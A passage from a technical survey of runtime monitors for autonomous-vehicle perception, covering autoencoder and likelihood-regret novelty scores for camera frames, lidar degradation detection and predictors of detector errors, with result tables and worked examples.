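The sum of the *K*ⱼ can serve as a novelty score, but many latent numbers may carry almost no information. For example, a latent number with *μ* = 0.1 and *σ* = 1 has a *K* of 0.005, while one with *μ* = 2 and *σ* = 0.2 has a *K* of about 3.1. An engineer can select the informative ones by encoding recordings in which a single condition changes, such as the amount of rain, and keeping those whose *K* changes most. This also gives a clue to what has changed. *Efficient Multi-Class Out-of-Distribution Reasoning for Perception Based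 Networks* (2020) presents a single monitor of this general kind, meant to identify the factor behind a shift, such as weather, lighting or traffic density, and demonstrates it on a driving controller in the simulator CARLA. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder* (2021) also used CARLA, to test a VAE monitor for emergency braking. Selecting latent numbers requires examples of the changed conditions, so the monitor may be less sensitive to changes that nobody recorded.

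### SelfOracle

In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019) tested whether reconstruction error can warn of misbehaviour, which they defined as a collision or a departure from the road. Their monitor, SelfOracle, used autoencoders to reconstruct the camera input of three networks that steer a car in the Udacity driving simulator. They trained the autoencoders on laps driven by people in ordinary conditions, then let the networks drive 72 simulations on three tracks. Most of these simulations included a day-night cycle, rain, snow or fog, or a combination.

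The threshold came from a gamma distribution fitted to the reconstruction errors on ordinary frames. If the errors of single pixels are roughly normal, the average of their squares roughly follows this distribution. In one example with a VAE, the fitted shape was 15 and the rate 392, which gives a mean error of 0.038. The threshold is then about 0.056 for an intended false alarm rate of 5%, or 0.065 for 1%.

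Stocco and colleagues divided the drives into windows of about three seconds. The monitor had to raise an alarm in a window that ended more than four seconds before the misbehaviour. AUROC here measures how well the score separates these windows from others.

| Method | AUROC | Misbehaviours predicted, 5% setting | Ordinary windows with a false alarm, 5% setting | Misbehaviours predicted, 1% setting |
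|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.924 | 77.0% | 4.6% | 55.9% |
| Autoencoder with one hidden layer | 0.907 | 72.4% | 5.2% | 59.7% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.864 | 3.6% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Prediction from previous frames | 0.915 | 9.8% | 0% | 3.5% |
| Distance in features of an ImageNet network | 0.799 | 32.7% | 5.4% | 20.9% |

In the paper's detailed results, the setting that predicted 77% of misbehaviours had a false alarm rate of 4.6%, not the 1% stated in the introduction. With three-second windows, that is roughly one false alarm a minute in ordinary driving. At the 1% setting, the VAE's measured false alarm rate was 0.2%, or about one every 25 minutes, but it predicted only 56% of misbehaviours.

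The method that predicts frames from previous ones had nearly the same AUROC as the VAE but predicted far fewer misbehaviours. Its threshold was probably much too high, since it raised no false alarms at a setting intended to allow 5%. Setting the threshold from a fitted distribution can therefore make a detector perform badly even when its score is good. Measuring the false alarm rate on new ordinary drives would have revealed the problem.

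In unusual conditions, 1,027 of the VAE's 1,432 alarms came in windows that did not precede a misbehaviour. Stocco and colleagues count these as false alarms, but many would be correct for a shift monitor, because the car was driving in snow or darkness that was absent from the training laps.

SelfOracle also doesn't use any information about how the steering network processes a frame. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, call this the main criticism of SelfOracle, since its autoencoder and the steering network share only their training data. In the same simulator, they measured how much the steering outputs varied between several trained copies of the network, or between repeated runs with some neurons switched off at random. These methods detected 6–15% more failures than SelfOracle and a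 monitor based on attention maps.

### Why fog can be easier to copy than a street

Autoencoders often lose fine detail, so a frame with little detail can have a low error even if it is unfamiliar. Fog removes detail. In a simple model, uniform fog mixes each pixel with a constant grey value *A*:

*x*fog = *t* *x* + (1 − *t*)*A*

where *t* is the share of the original contrast that remains. Suppose a linear autoencoder copies uniform grey perfectly. The difference between frame and copy then shrinks by the factor *t*, and the squared error by *t*². With *t* = 0.4, a street that scored 0.010 in clear weather scores 0.0016 in fog. An ordinary street with leaves, railings and sharp shadows may score far higher than either. The monitor would then treat the foggy frame as the most familiar of the three.

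Pomerleau's correlation would avoid this reversal but still fail to detect the fog, because reducing the contrast of both the image and its reconstruction leaves *ρ* unchanged. Real fog thickens with distance and real autoencoders are not linear, so the actual effect has to be measured.

*Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) reports a similar effect in a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs used in several tests of activation monitors. The paper gives each image's estimated likelihood under the model in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs needed 4.12 bits on average, pictures of house numbers 3.63 and single-colour images 2.49. The VAE thus gave two kinds of image it was not trained on a higher likelihood than new photographs from CIFAR-10. Random noise, which has no structure to exploit, needed 5.98 bits.

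The effect also occurs with driving images, but not in every autoencoder. In the master's thesis *Novel Scenario Detection in Road Traffic Images* (Chalmers University of Technology), Kratz (2019) trained several autoencoders on a simulated motorway in sunshine and tested them on the same motorway in heavy fog. The reconstruction error of a plain convolutional autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.969. The AUROC was 0.330, well below chance, for an autoencoder trained to remove added noise and to fool a second network that tried to distinguish its reconstructions from real frames.

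In that second case, some foggy frames had lower errors than ordinary frames, and others had higher errors. An alarm for unusually low errors as well as high ones would catch more of the foggy frames. It could still miss fog of intermediate density, which could produce an ordinary error.

### Correcting for complexity

One group of remedies changes how the monitor compares a frame with its copy. A perceptual loss compares their features in a neural network instead of their pixels:

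*s*(*x*) = ‖*φ*(*x*) − *φ*(*x*′)‖²

where *φ* gives the activations of a chosen layer. A missing pedestrian can then count for more than slightly blurred leaves. Alternatively, the monitor can run the perception network on both frames and compare the outputs. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (2021) proposes a semantic error for a related reason, which is that pixel-based autoencoders also copy unfamiliar images that share a common structure with the training images.

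*Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (2019) combines a new loss with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, and reports better results than earlier work on driving images. These comparisons could still fail in fog. If the fog hides every car, the perception network may detect nothing in either the frame or its reconstruction, and the two results will match.

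A more direct correction subtracts an estimate of the image's complexity, such as its size after lossless compression. Another option is a distance between latent codes. Xiao and colleagues compared both with likelihood regret, which measures how much the VAE's explanation of an image improves when the code is tuned to that image alone. The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate the log-likelihood of the image using the trained encoder and decoder.
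2. Keep the decoder fixed and adjust the encoder, or just the means and standard deviations it outputs, until this one image is as likely as possible.
3. Subtract the first log-likelihood from the new one.

Suppose tuning raises the log-likelihood of a foggy frame from −2,000 to −1,700 and that of an ordinary street from −5,000 to −4,950. The foggy frame has the higher likelihood both times because it is simpler, but its regret is 300, compared with 50 for the street. The encoder had a good code ready for the street and a poor one for the fog. The table gives AUROCs for the VAE trained on CIFAR-10:

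| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Corrected for compressed size (PNG) | Mahalanobis distance of the code | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colour | 0.258 | 1.000 | 0.431 | 0.974 |
| House numbers | 0.193 | 0.912 | 0.279 | 0.875 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.008 | 0.994 | 0.027 | 0.998 |
| Faces | 0.465 | 0.641 | 0.576 | 0.714 |
| Other scenes (LSUN) | 0.494 | 0.624 | 0.527 | 0.691 |
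| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.983 | 0.994 |

Likelihood regret was the only score that never fell below chance. The compression correction worked well on simple images but overcorrected for noise, which hardly compresses. Keeping the decoder fixed is essential to likelihood regret. When Xiao and colleagues tuned the decoder too, the AUROC for house numbers fell to 0.195, because the VAE could then adapt to almost any image.

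Regret performed worst on faces and other scenes, whose textures resemble those of CIFAR-10 photographs. A street in light fog may be closer to these cases than to a single-colour image. Regret is also too slow to compute. It took just under 0.3 seconds for a very small image, while a camera recording ten frames a second leaves 0.1 seconds for a much larger one. Keser and colleagues also object to how much computation generative detectors need.

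In *Monitoring perception reliability in autonomous driving*, Goyal, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared three scores on driving camera data: the reconstruction error of a VAE, likelihood regret, and SSD, which measures distance between features that a network has learned without labels. Reconstruction error did not separate familiar from unfamiliar data in all scenarios. The other two did fairly well and were highly correlated with a depth-estimation network's errors. This supports the correction for complexity, but SSD's success suggests that a feature distance may work about as well without a generative model.

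### Diffusion models and predicted frames

Newer generative models produce far sharper pictures than a VAE, so a monitor that uses one should have less trouble with detailed ordinary streets. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. To score a frame, the monitor first mixes it with random noise *ε*:

*x*noisy = √*a* · *x* + √(1 − *a*) · *ε*

A model trained on ordinary frames then removes the noise, and the score is the difference between the result and the original. The noise limits how much information reaches the copy, as the short code does in an autoencoder. The model can return almost any frame intact when *a* is close to 1, but when *a* is close to 0 it has to generate a new street, so even ordinary frames get high scores. Noise also hides fine detail before it hides large, smooth areas, so foggy frames could still be easier to restore than busy ones. Removing the noise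 usually takes several passes through a large network, which adds to the computing time.

A world model predicts how a scene will develop, typically from recent frames and the vehicle's own actions. The novelty score is the difference between the predicted frame and the one the camera then records. This method uses motion, which a single-frame autoencoder ignores. However, the recent frames already contain any fog or darkness, so a model that simply continues what they show may predict accurately even in unfamiliar weather. The score also depends on how predictable events in the scene are. It tends to be low for almost any scene while the car waits at a red light, and high when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, even on an ordinary street.

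Next-frame error therefore seems better suited to detecting sudden events than a lasting change in appearance. SelfOracle's method of predicting the current frame from previous ones is an early, small version of this approach. Its AUROC was almost the same as the VAE's, but the weather and light in the simulations kept changing, which may have made the frames harder to predict than they would be in steady fog.

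### Simulated and real roads

Most tests of detectors for changes in weather, lighting or sensors add artificial changes to images or use a simulator, according to Ferreira and colleagues. Kratz used both simulated and real images, with the same methods. The real reference frames showed sunny motorways and country roads, and the shifted frames showed rain or a city centre. The table gives AUROCs:

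| Score | Simulated fog | Simulated city | Real rain | Real city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, plain autoencoder | 0.969 | 0.997 | 0.748 | 0.948 |
| Distance from the centre of the training features | 0.977 | 0.992 | 0.807 | 0.781 |
| Reconstruction error, autoencoder trained to fool a second network | 0.330 | 0.999 | 0.560 | 0.705 |
| Output of that second network | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.498 | 0.507 |
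| Estimated density | 0.955 | 0.021 | 0.427 | 0.385 |

Every score that worked in simulation did worse on real roads. Most strikingly, the second network's output was almost perfect in simulation but no better than chance on real images. The weather results also depend on the type of weather, not only on whether the images are simulated or real, because heavy fog often changes a picture more than rain does.

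The feature distance uses an encoder that Kratz first trained as part of an autoencoder and then retrained to place ordinary frames close to a single point. It did better than reconstruction error on real rain but much worse on real city frames. City streets contain more detail than country roads, which may have helped reconstruction error detect the city frames. If a monitor were trained on city streets and tested on country roads, this difference could make the shift harder for reconstruction error to detect.

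Even the real results are probably optimistic. Kratz took the ordinary frames from five videos at five frames a second and split them randomly between training and testing. Most test frames therefore had a near-duplicate in the training set, recorded a fraction of a second earlier or later. The shifted frames came from other videos, so differences in the route or the camera's position could also have helped separate them from the ordinary ones.

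Kratz left out a third collection, BDD100K, because initial tests suggested that it was even harder. He thought this was probably because it contains 100,000 separate drives, compared with 74 in the real collection he used and one in the simulated data. Ranjbar and colleagues' autoencoder had weak results on BDD100K, especially in rain, which is consistent with the collection being harder.

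## Detecting a changed or degraded lidar scan

Lidar scans differ from pictures in ways that affect every novelty score. A lidar sends out laser pulses in a fixed pattern of directions and records the distance and intensity (strength) of each reflection, or return. A picture has a value at every pixel, but a lidar scan has no point where no reflection comes back.

The points also become sparser with distance. Suppose a lidar sends a pulse every 0.2° horizontally and every 0.4° vertically. The back of a car, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high, then produces about 1,100 points at 10 m but only about 44 at 50 m. An average over all points therefore mostly describes the area close to the lidar.

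### How a scan changes

Rain, fog, snow and spray reflect some pulses too early, which creates noise points near the sensor, and scatter others so that they never return. Dreissig, Scheuble and colleagues note in *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2023) that more rain does not always mean a worse scan. The effect also depends on the laser. *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023) describes one drive through heavy rain in which a 905 nm lidar picked up scattered noise from drops and splashes. A 1550 nm lidar on the same route lost many points and much intensity, and its noise formed clusters close to the sensor. A monitor tuned to scattered noise could miss those clusters.

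*The RoboDrive Challenge* (2024) lists three hardware faults: lost points, dead beams and a restricted field of view. If one beam of a 32-beam lidar fails, the total number of points falls by only about 3%, which could easily be ordinary variation between streets. Counting returns per beam would reveal the failure, because the count for that beam falls to zero. Dirt on the sensor cover can similarly empty one sector. Missing points don't always indicate a fault, though. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of faults with a toolkit for simulating them, also lists dark surfaces that reflect too little light as a cause.

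A new model of lidar changes the whole scan. Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, point out that lidars differ so much in beam layout and intensity values that data from one collection is difficult to use with another. A monitor might then raise an alarm on every scan from the new lidar, as it might on every image from a new camera.

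### A quality score computed from the points

The score in *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* needs no training. Cars and walls have continuous surfaces, so neighbouring pulses usually return similar distances, whereas noise points often have neighbours at very different distances. The software divides the field of view into cells by direction. For a cell with *N* points at distances *r*ᵢ and mean distance *r̄*, it computes the spatial autocorrelation:

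*I* = (*N*/*W*) · Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)(*r*ⱼ − *r̄*) / Σᵢ (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)²

The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is one over the squared angle between two different points, and *W* is the sum of the weights. A cell with a single point gets −1. The paper also allows equal weights, but these make *I* equal to −1/(*N* − 1) whatever the distances are, so only weights that depend on the angle are useful.

If four evenly spaced points have distances of 10, 10, 20 and 20 m, as for two cars side by side, *I* is 0.11. If the distances alternate between 10 and 20 m, the variance is the same, but *I* is −0.72.

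Clustered noise in heavy rain would pass this test, so the score also uses the average intensity *γ̄* in each cell:

*K* = exp(*k* · max(0, *γ*ref − *γ̄*)/*γ*ref),  *s* = average of *K* · *I* over all cells

where *γ*ref is the usual intensity in clear weather and *k* is a constant. Low values of *s* mean poor quality, so −*s* would be the novelty score. With *k* = 1 and half the usual intensity, *K* is 1.65 and the alternating cell falls from −0.72 to −1.19. The same factor raises a cell with positive *I*, so weak returns can also make a scan look better. In the heavy rain drive, the factor did help to separate rain from ordinary scans for the 1550 nm lidar.

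The test data covered over 230 hours and 10,000 miles of lidar operation on trucks, on public roads and test tracks, with 93% of it in clear weather. The researchers scored one scan per second and inspected those that scored below −0.4. About 16,000 of these showed visible noise, mostly from rain, fog and dust, and about 250 did not. More than 95% of these false alarms came from power lines, vegetation and vehicles passing close by. The score also dropped for about ten seconds when a lidar with faulty shielding passed a mobile phone mast.

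The paper reports checking about 82,800 scans, which is probably too low by a factor of ten, because one scan per second for 230 hours makes 828,000. Rain and fog took up 6.9% of the hours, which would be only about 5,700 of 82,800 scans, far fewer than the number with noise. The 250 false flags in 230 hours are easier to interpret as a rate of about one an hour. Lowering the threshold to −0.5 removed about three quarters of the false flags and kept over 70% of the noisy scans. Lowering it to −1.0 removed over 99% of the false flags but kept just over 15% of the noisy scans.

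These are good results for such a simple formula, but the miss rate is unknown because the researchers did not inspect scans that scored above −0.4. The score measures noise rather than distance from any training data. A clean scan of an unfamiliar city would probably pass, and a dead beam might barely change the score.

### Learning what ordinary scans look like

A learned monitor usually needs a grid instead of a list of points. The grid can be a bird's-eye view, which divides the ground into squares and stores, for example, the number of points in each, or a range image, which has one pixel per direction and stores distance and intensity. In a range image, the horizontal angle atan2(*y*, *x*) of a point (*x*, *y*, *z*) at distance *r* sets its column, and the vertical angle arcsin(*z*/*r*) sets its row. If the image has 2,048 columns for the full circle, a point at 45° lies 256 columns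 from straight ahead.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Lidar degradation quantification for autonomous driving in rain*, treated rain as an anomaly in the whole scan. They projected each scan to an intensity image and used DeepSAD, a method that trains a network *f* to place ordinary inputs close to a centre *c* and known anomalies far from it. The novelty score is the distance

*s*(*x*) = ‖*f*(*x*) − *c*‖

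*Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports that the score had a rank correlation of up to 0.82 with rainfall on simulated drives, though rainfall is only an approximate measure of degradation. Zhang and colleagues also evaluated the score on real data.

An autoencoder could score the same images by reconstruction error, but it might have the same weakness here as it does with foggy camera frames. Fog that removes distant returns leaves large empty areas, which are easy to reconstruct.

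Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*, described each scan by 12 numbers, without using images. These included the number of returns, the density of points in 3 m cubes, the typical intensity and the disagreement between lidar and radar estimates of position. They standardised all 12 and used an autoencoder to reconstruct them in windows of 100 scans. The score was the mean squared error over all 1,200 values. The monitor raised an alarm when the average of the last 50 scores exceeded the 99th percentile of scores in clear air.

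They tested it on a ground robot in tunnels, with two runs in clear air and two in dense artificial smoke. It detected the smoke and caused no unnecessary switch to radar in clear air, although the training data came from one of the clear routes. In one smoke run, the lidar stopped delivering scans. Reconstruction error can't detect this because there is no new scan to score, so the monitor also raises an alarm when the latest scan is more than 1.5 seconds old. Any lidar monitor needs such a timer. At five scans a second, the window covers 20 seconds, which is a long time for a car.

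### Reading the layers of a 3D detector

A 3D detector's activations are a third source of information about the scan. The most detailed tests use them to predict errors rather than to detect shift. In *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) labelled a scan as an error if the detector missed at least one object, meaning that no predicted box had an IoU above 0.7 with the object's true box. They then trained a small image network, ResNet18, to predict this label from the detector's activations.

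They used the detector PointPillars on KITTI and the detector CenterPoint on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 drives in Boston and Singapore. Both detectors first convert the points into a grid of features, which a backbone then processes. The last two columns of the table are for nuScenes:

| Activations read | AUROC, KITTI | AUROC, nuScenes | Errors caught | Error-free scans with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
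| Grid before the backbone | 0.842 | 0.920 | 89.95% | 20.55% |
| Middle layer | 0.837 | 0.933 | 90.60% | 20.55% |
| Last layer | 0.804 | 0.892 | 85.81% | 28.77% |
| All three combined | 0.831 | 0.929 | 86.30% | 13.50% |
| Mean, maximum and spread of the last layer | 0.600 | 0.732 | 92.17% | 73.93% |

Earlier layers did better on both collections, perhaps because they keep more of the sparse detail. But the grid before the backbone is large, and reading it took 11.5 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with about 2 for the middle layer or the combination. The poor result in the last row is a concern for shift monitors, which often reduce a layer to averages. According to Yatbaz and colleagues, far less than 1% of the values in these activation maps are non-zero, so averaging a map mostly means averaging zeros.

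Yatbaz and colleagues count an ordinary scan as an error if the detector misses one hidden cyclist, but not a foggy scan in which it finds everything. They trained and tested on the same datasets and left performance under domain shift to future work.

The AUROC also depends on which missed objects count as errors. *Integrity Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) counted only objects at least partly inside an ellipse around the car, 50 m long and 20 m wide. With the last layer and the full scan as input, the AUROC on nuScenes was 0.770, compared with 0.892 when objects anywhere counted. Cropping the scan to the ellipse raised the AUROC from 0.770 to 0.809. On KITTI, counting only objects in the ellipse raised the AUROC from 0.804 to 0.835, but cropping the scan lowered it to 0.738. Error detection can therefore look accurate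 for the whole scan but be less reliable for the objects nearest the car.

A more recent monitor includes a score that would also suit shift detection. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, summarised each of 640 feature maps in CenterPoint by its mean, standard deviation, maximum, 5th percentile and 95th percentile. This gives a vector *v* of 3,200 numbers, with each layer's part scaled to length 1. One of their baselines is the average squared distance to the 50 nearest vectors *v*ⱼ from error-free training scans:

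*s*(*v*) = (1/50) Σ ‖*v* − *v*ⱼ‖²

On nuScenes, this distance had an AUROC of 0.617 for predicting missed objects in a corridor ahead of the car. A trained network that read two early blocks reached 0.686 from single scans and 0.704 from four consecutive scans. When set to catch 95% of errors, the four-scan version also raised an alarm on 75.9% of error-free scans.

The detector's own confidence scored 0.436, worse than chance, which the researchers attribute to scans with errors containing more objects. If they are right, an error predictor may partly be detecting crowded streets. That would help predict misses but would not show whether the scan resembles the training data.

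Huang and colleagues tested shift scores on PointPillars features, including the Mahalanobis distance and normalizing flows, but for single objects. They used one feature vector per detection because the full map would mix in other objects and the surroundings. The surroundings are useful, however, for judging the whole scan. An obvious experiment would be to fit a Mahalanobis distance to pooled early-layer features and test it in real rain and on a new sensor.

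### Pooling scores for single points

Many lidar methods score each point, which leaves the engineer to combine the scores. Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-based Detection of Adverse Weather Effects in LiDAR Data*, trained a network on labelled weather points and computed an energy for each point *i* from its class scores *f*ᵢ(*k*):

*E*ᵢ = −log Σₖ exp(*f*ᵢ(*k*))

A point with class scores of 8, 1 and 0 has an energy of about −8.0, and one with scores of 1, 1 and 0 has an energy of about −1.9. The second point fits no class well, so it is more likely to be spray or snow. When training and test data contained the same kind of weather, the AUROC for single points was between 0.98 and nearly 1 on four datasets. One of these datasets was recorded in a weather chamber, and another used simulated fog.

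A simple scan score is the share of points whose energy exceeds a threshold *τ*:

*q* = (number of points with *E*ᵢ > *τ*)/*N*

If *τ* accepts 95% of ordinary points, *q* is about 5% in clear weather, so the scan's alarm threshold has to be higher than 5%.

Pooling can hide heavy fog, because missing points have no energy. Suppose a clear scan has 100,000 points, of which 3% exceed *τ*. Fog removes 60,000 of them and adds 1,000 noise points, all above *τ*. If 3% of the remaining original points exceed *τ*, *q* rises only from 3% to 5.4%. The monitor should therefore also check the number of returns, preferably by distance and direction.

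Averaging over a whole scan also hides small objects. Shojaei Miandashti, Zou and Mehltretter (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR Scene Semantic Segmentation*, fitted one Gaussian per class to the 32 features that a lidar segmenter computes for each point. They flagged a point if its squared Mahalanobis distance to every Gaussian exceeded the 97.5th percentile of a chi-square distribution, about 49.5. This caught 97.6% of points from an outlier class left out of training and flagged 3.36% of ordinary points. At those rates, a scan of 100,000 ordinary points would have 3,360 false flags, and an unknown object with 50 points would raise the flagged share by only about 0.05 percentage points.

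The reported precision of 0.97 corresponds to equal numbers of outlier and ordinary points. If only 1% of points were outliers, the same true and false positive rates would give a precision of about 0.23.

Scoring regions separately preserves more information. *Quantifying point cloud realism through adversarially learned latent representations* (2021) presents a learned score for local parts of a scan. The score picked out a sector with added noise and oddities such as a road with extreme height changes and branches hanging into view. A monitor could raise an alarm when several neighbouring regions score badly.

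### Few tests on real shifts

Whole-scan monitors have rarely been tested under real changes in conditions. The main tests covered here use the truck recordings, the real rain data of Zhang and colleagues, and the tunnel runs with smoke. Dreissig and colleagues describe scan-level weather classifiers with satisfactory results, but note that most weather and degradation methods were developed and tested on weather-chamber data. Recent anomaly benchmarks do not test whole-scan monitors. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025) measures performance on points and objects, and *DriveOSS* (2026) requires an anomaly score for every point.

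Suitable recordings include *SMART-Rain* (2023), which combines lidar and camera data from a full-size vehicle with sensor measurements of rainfall, and *SMART-Degradation*, a collection for evaluating lidar in rain. Dreissig and colleagues list several more with real fog or snow, but each uses a different set of sensors. A fair test of the effect of weather needs clear and snowy scans from the same vehicle, because comparing clear scans from one collection with snowy scans from another would partly measure the difference between the lidars.

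## Checking whether the score predicts perception errors

Most of the results so far measure how well a score separates shifted frames from ordinary ones. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that this is the wrong thing to measure. A monitor exists to stop wrong outputs from reaching the rest of the system, so they think engineers should judge it by how well its alarms match the network's errors. They consider shift detection a poor proxy for detecting those errors.

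### Familiar but wrong, unfamiliar but right

Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a network *f* as the set of inputs it gets right:

scope(*f*) = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = *y*(*x*)}

where *y*(*x*) is the correct answer. An input outside this set is out of model scope. Retraining the network changes its scope, whereas the training distribution is the same for every network trained on the same data. Familiarity and correctness can therefore come apart:

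| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Clear street, every object found | Clear street, half-hidden cyclist missed |
| Unfamiliar input | Light fog, every object found | Dense fog, several cars missed |

A perfect shift monitor raises an alarm in every cell of the bottom row, while a perfect error detector raises one in every cell of the right-hand column. The shift monitor raises no alarm in the cyclist case, which is dangerous, and its alarm in light fog takes a working perception system out of service.

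The sizes of these two cells depend on the network and the strength of the shift. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. Suppose a perfect shift monitor receives equal numbers of original images and images brightened by a factor of 3. It rejects all the brightened images, although the network classifies 55% of them correctly. It catches 88% of the network's errors and misses the other 12%, which occur on original images.

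The main experiment simulated such a perfect monitor in 54 scenarios, combining 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two network designs. The monitor caught a median of less than 93% of errors when the images showed unknown classes, and a smaller share when they had adversarial changes or changes such as blur and brightness.

These shares also depend on how many of the test images are shifted, which the experimenter decides. If only 1% of the images in the brightness example were shifted, the perfect monitor would catch about 7% of the errors. The argument is stronger for driving, where most frames are familiar, so most errors may be on familiar frames.

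Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, including the Mahalanobis distance and Henzinger's boxes, and found that the ranking changed with the task. The boxes clearly had the highest recall for errors, but not for shifts. Excluding misclassified training images when fitting the boxes raised their average recall for errors from 0.75 to 0.77, with almost no loss of precision.

An unfamiliar input may also be harmless for the system as a whole. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to balance a pole on a simulated cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many settings, the cart's movements became very unlike those in training, but the pole stayed up. Lin and colleagues prefer to directly predict violations of a safety rule, such as a collision.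 Their method can't replace a perception monitor because it assumes error-free knowledge of the map, the vehicle's state and the obstacles.

### What counts as an error

Guérin and colleagues consider errors easier to define than shifts. That is true for a classifier, which gives one answer per image, but a detector's output on a driving frame with twenty objects is rarely all right or all wrong. An engineer could count a frame as an error if the detector misses any object, if it misses a person, or if a summary measure falls below a limit. Changing the definition can move a frame from one column of the table to the other, even if the detector stays the same. Unknown classes are also less clear-cut for a detector than for a classifier, which cannot label them correctly. A detector may mislabel an auto-rickshaw and still find everything else in the frame.

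*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out of model scope" in a second sense, for inputs where the network's internal representation lacks the features that its output layer relies on. A monitor can check for this without ground truth, but an input could pass the check and still produce a wrong output.

### Why detect shift anyway

A shift monitor has the practical advantage of needing no examples of errors. Training an error predictor requires labelled frames that were not used to train the detector, because a detector makes unusually few errors on its own training data. The detector must also fail on enough of those frames to provide examples of errors.

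An alarm can also be reasonable when the output turns out to be right, because accuracy measured in testing is an average over the test frames and may not hold in other conditions. A detector that finds 95% of pedestrians on German streets by day may do just as well in fog, but if nobody has tested it there, the 95% figure is not evidence for trusting its output on a foggy frame.

An error predictor has the same limitation as the detector. It learns from known conditions, so its input in fog also differs from its training data. If it predicts no errors there, that is little evidence that perception is working correctly.

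Shift alarms are also useful to developers. Hodge and colleagues list possible responses that include retraining the perception model, retraining the shift detector and revising the safety case, as well as starting a fallback routine or warning the user. An error predictor would not alert developers that the fleet had started driving in a new kind of city if the perception model still worked well there.

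This evidence supports the claim that a shift monitor identifies where error rates are unknown, but it doesn't show that the monitor catches many errors.

### Building an error predictor

In *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020) trained a detector on 60% of the images and ran it on another 20%. For each image in the second set, they calculated the mean average precision (mAP), which reflects both missed and false detections. Average precision for one class is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the confidence threshold falls, and mAP is its average over classes. They counted an image as a failure if its mAP was below a chosen limit.

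Suppose a frame contains four cars and one pedestrian, and the detector finds three of the cars, with well-fitting boxes and no false detections. The average precision is about 0.75 for cars and 0 for pedestrians, so mAP is about 0.38, which counts as a failure if the limit is 0.5. If the detector had also found the fourth car, mAP would be 0.5 and the frame would count as a success, even though the detector still missed the only pedestrian.

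The predictor reads the last convolutional layer of the detector's backbone. It reduces each feature map to its mean, maximum and standard deviation, joins these numbers into one vector and passes it to a small classifier, which outputs the probability of failure. Rahman and colleagues tested it on the remaining 20% of the images, and also on a collection that neither the detector nor the predictor had seen. The table gives AUROCs with failures as the positives:

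| Trained on | Tested on | Backbone | Detector's average confidence | Pooled activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI | ResNet-18 | 0.320 | 0.902 |
| KITTI | KITTI | ResNet-50 | 0.358 | 0.846 |
| BDD100K | BDD100K | ResNet-18 | 0.653 | 0.820 |
| BDD100K | BDD100K | ResNet-50 | 0.665 | 0.795 |
| KITTI | BDD100K | ResNet-18 | 0.623 | 0.856 |
| KITTI | BDD100K | ResNet-50 | 0.710 | 0.825 |
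| BDD100K | KITTI | ResNet-18 | 0.507 | 0.696 |
| BDD100K | KITTI | ResNet-50 | 0.566 | 0.587 |

The predictor transferred well from KITTI to BDD100K but poorly from BDD100K to KITTI. In the second case, with the larger backbone, it did only slightly better than chance, and the detector's overall mAP fell from 0.499 to 0.259.

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that the predictor flagged more of the failures on new datasets than on familiar ones, for example 81.4% for the larger BDD100K detector on KITTI. But they don't report a false alarm rate. With an AUROC of 0.587, catching 81.4% of failures means also flagging at least 28% of successes, and probably well over half.

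The comparison with confidence may be weaker evidence for reading activations than it looks, because it uses only the average confidence of the detected objects. A fuller summary of the detector's output might do much better, although Keser and Knoll describe confidence-based signals as often poorly calibrated. Activations from a separate ImageNet network also came close to the detector's own in one case, with an AUROC of 0.831 compared with 0.846 for the larger backbone on KITTI.

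*Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020), a follow-up by the same researchers, predicts mAP over a sliding window because single-frame predictions can cause false alarms.

### Keeping the maps, or adding a vision model

In *Introspection of 2D Object Detection using Processed Neural Activation Patterns*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues replaced the pooled vector with the full activation maps and fed them to a ResNet-18, as in their lidar work. They also tried setting the weakest activations to zero before this step. Their detector was FCOS, and they counted a frame as an error if its mAP was below 0.5.

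| Input to the predictor | AUROC, BDD100K | Errors missed | AUROC, KITTI | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw maps | 0.779 | 24% | 0.807 | 37% |
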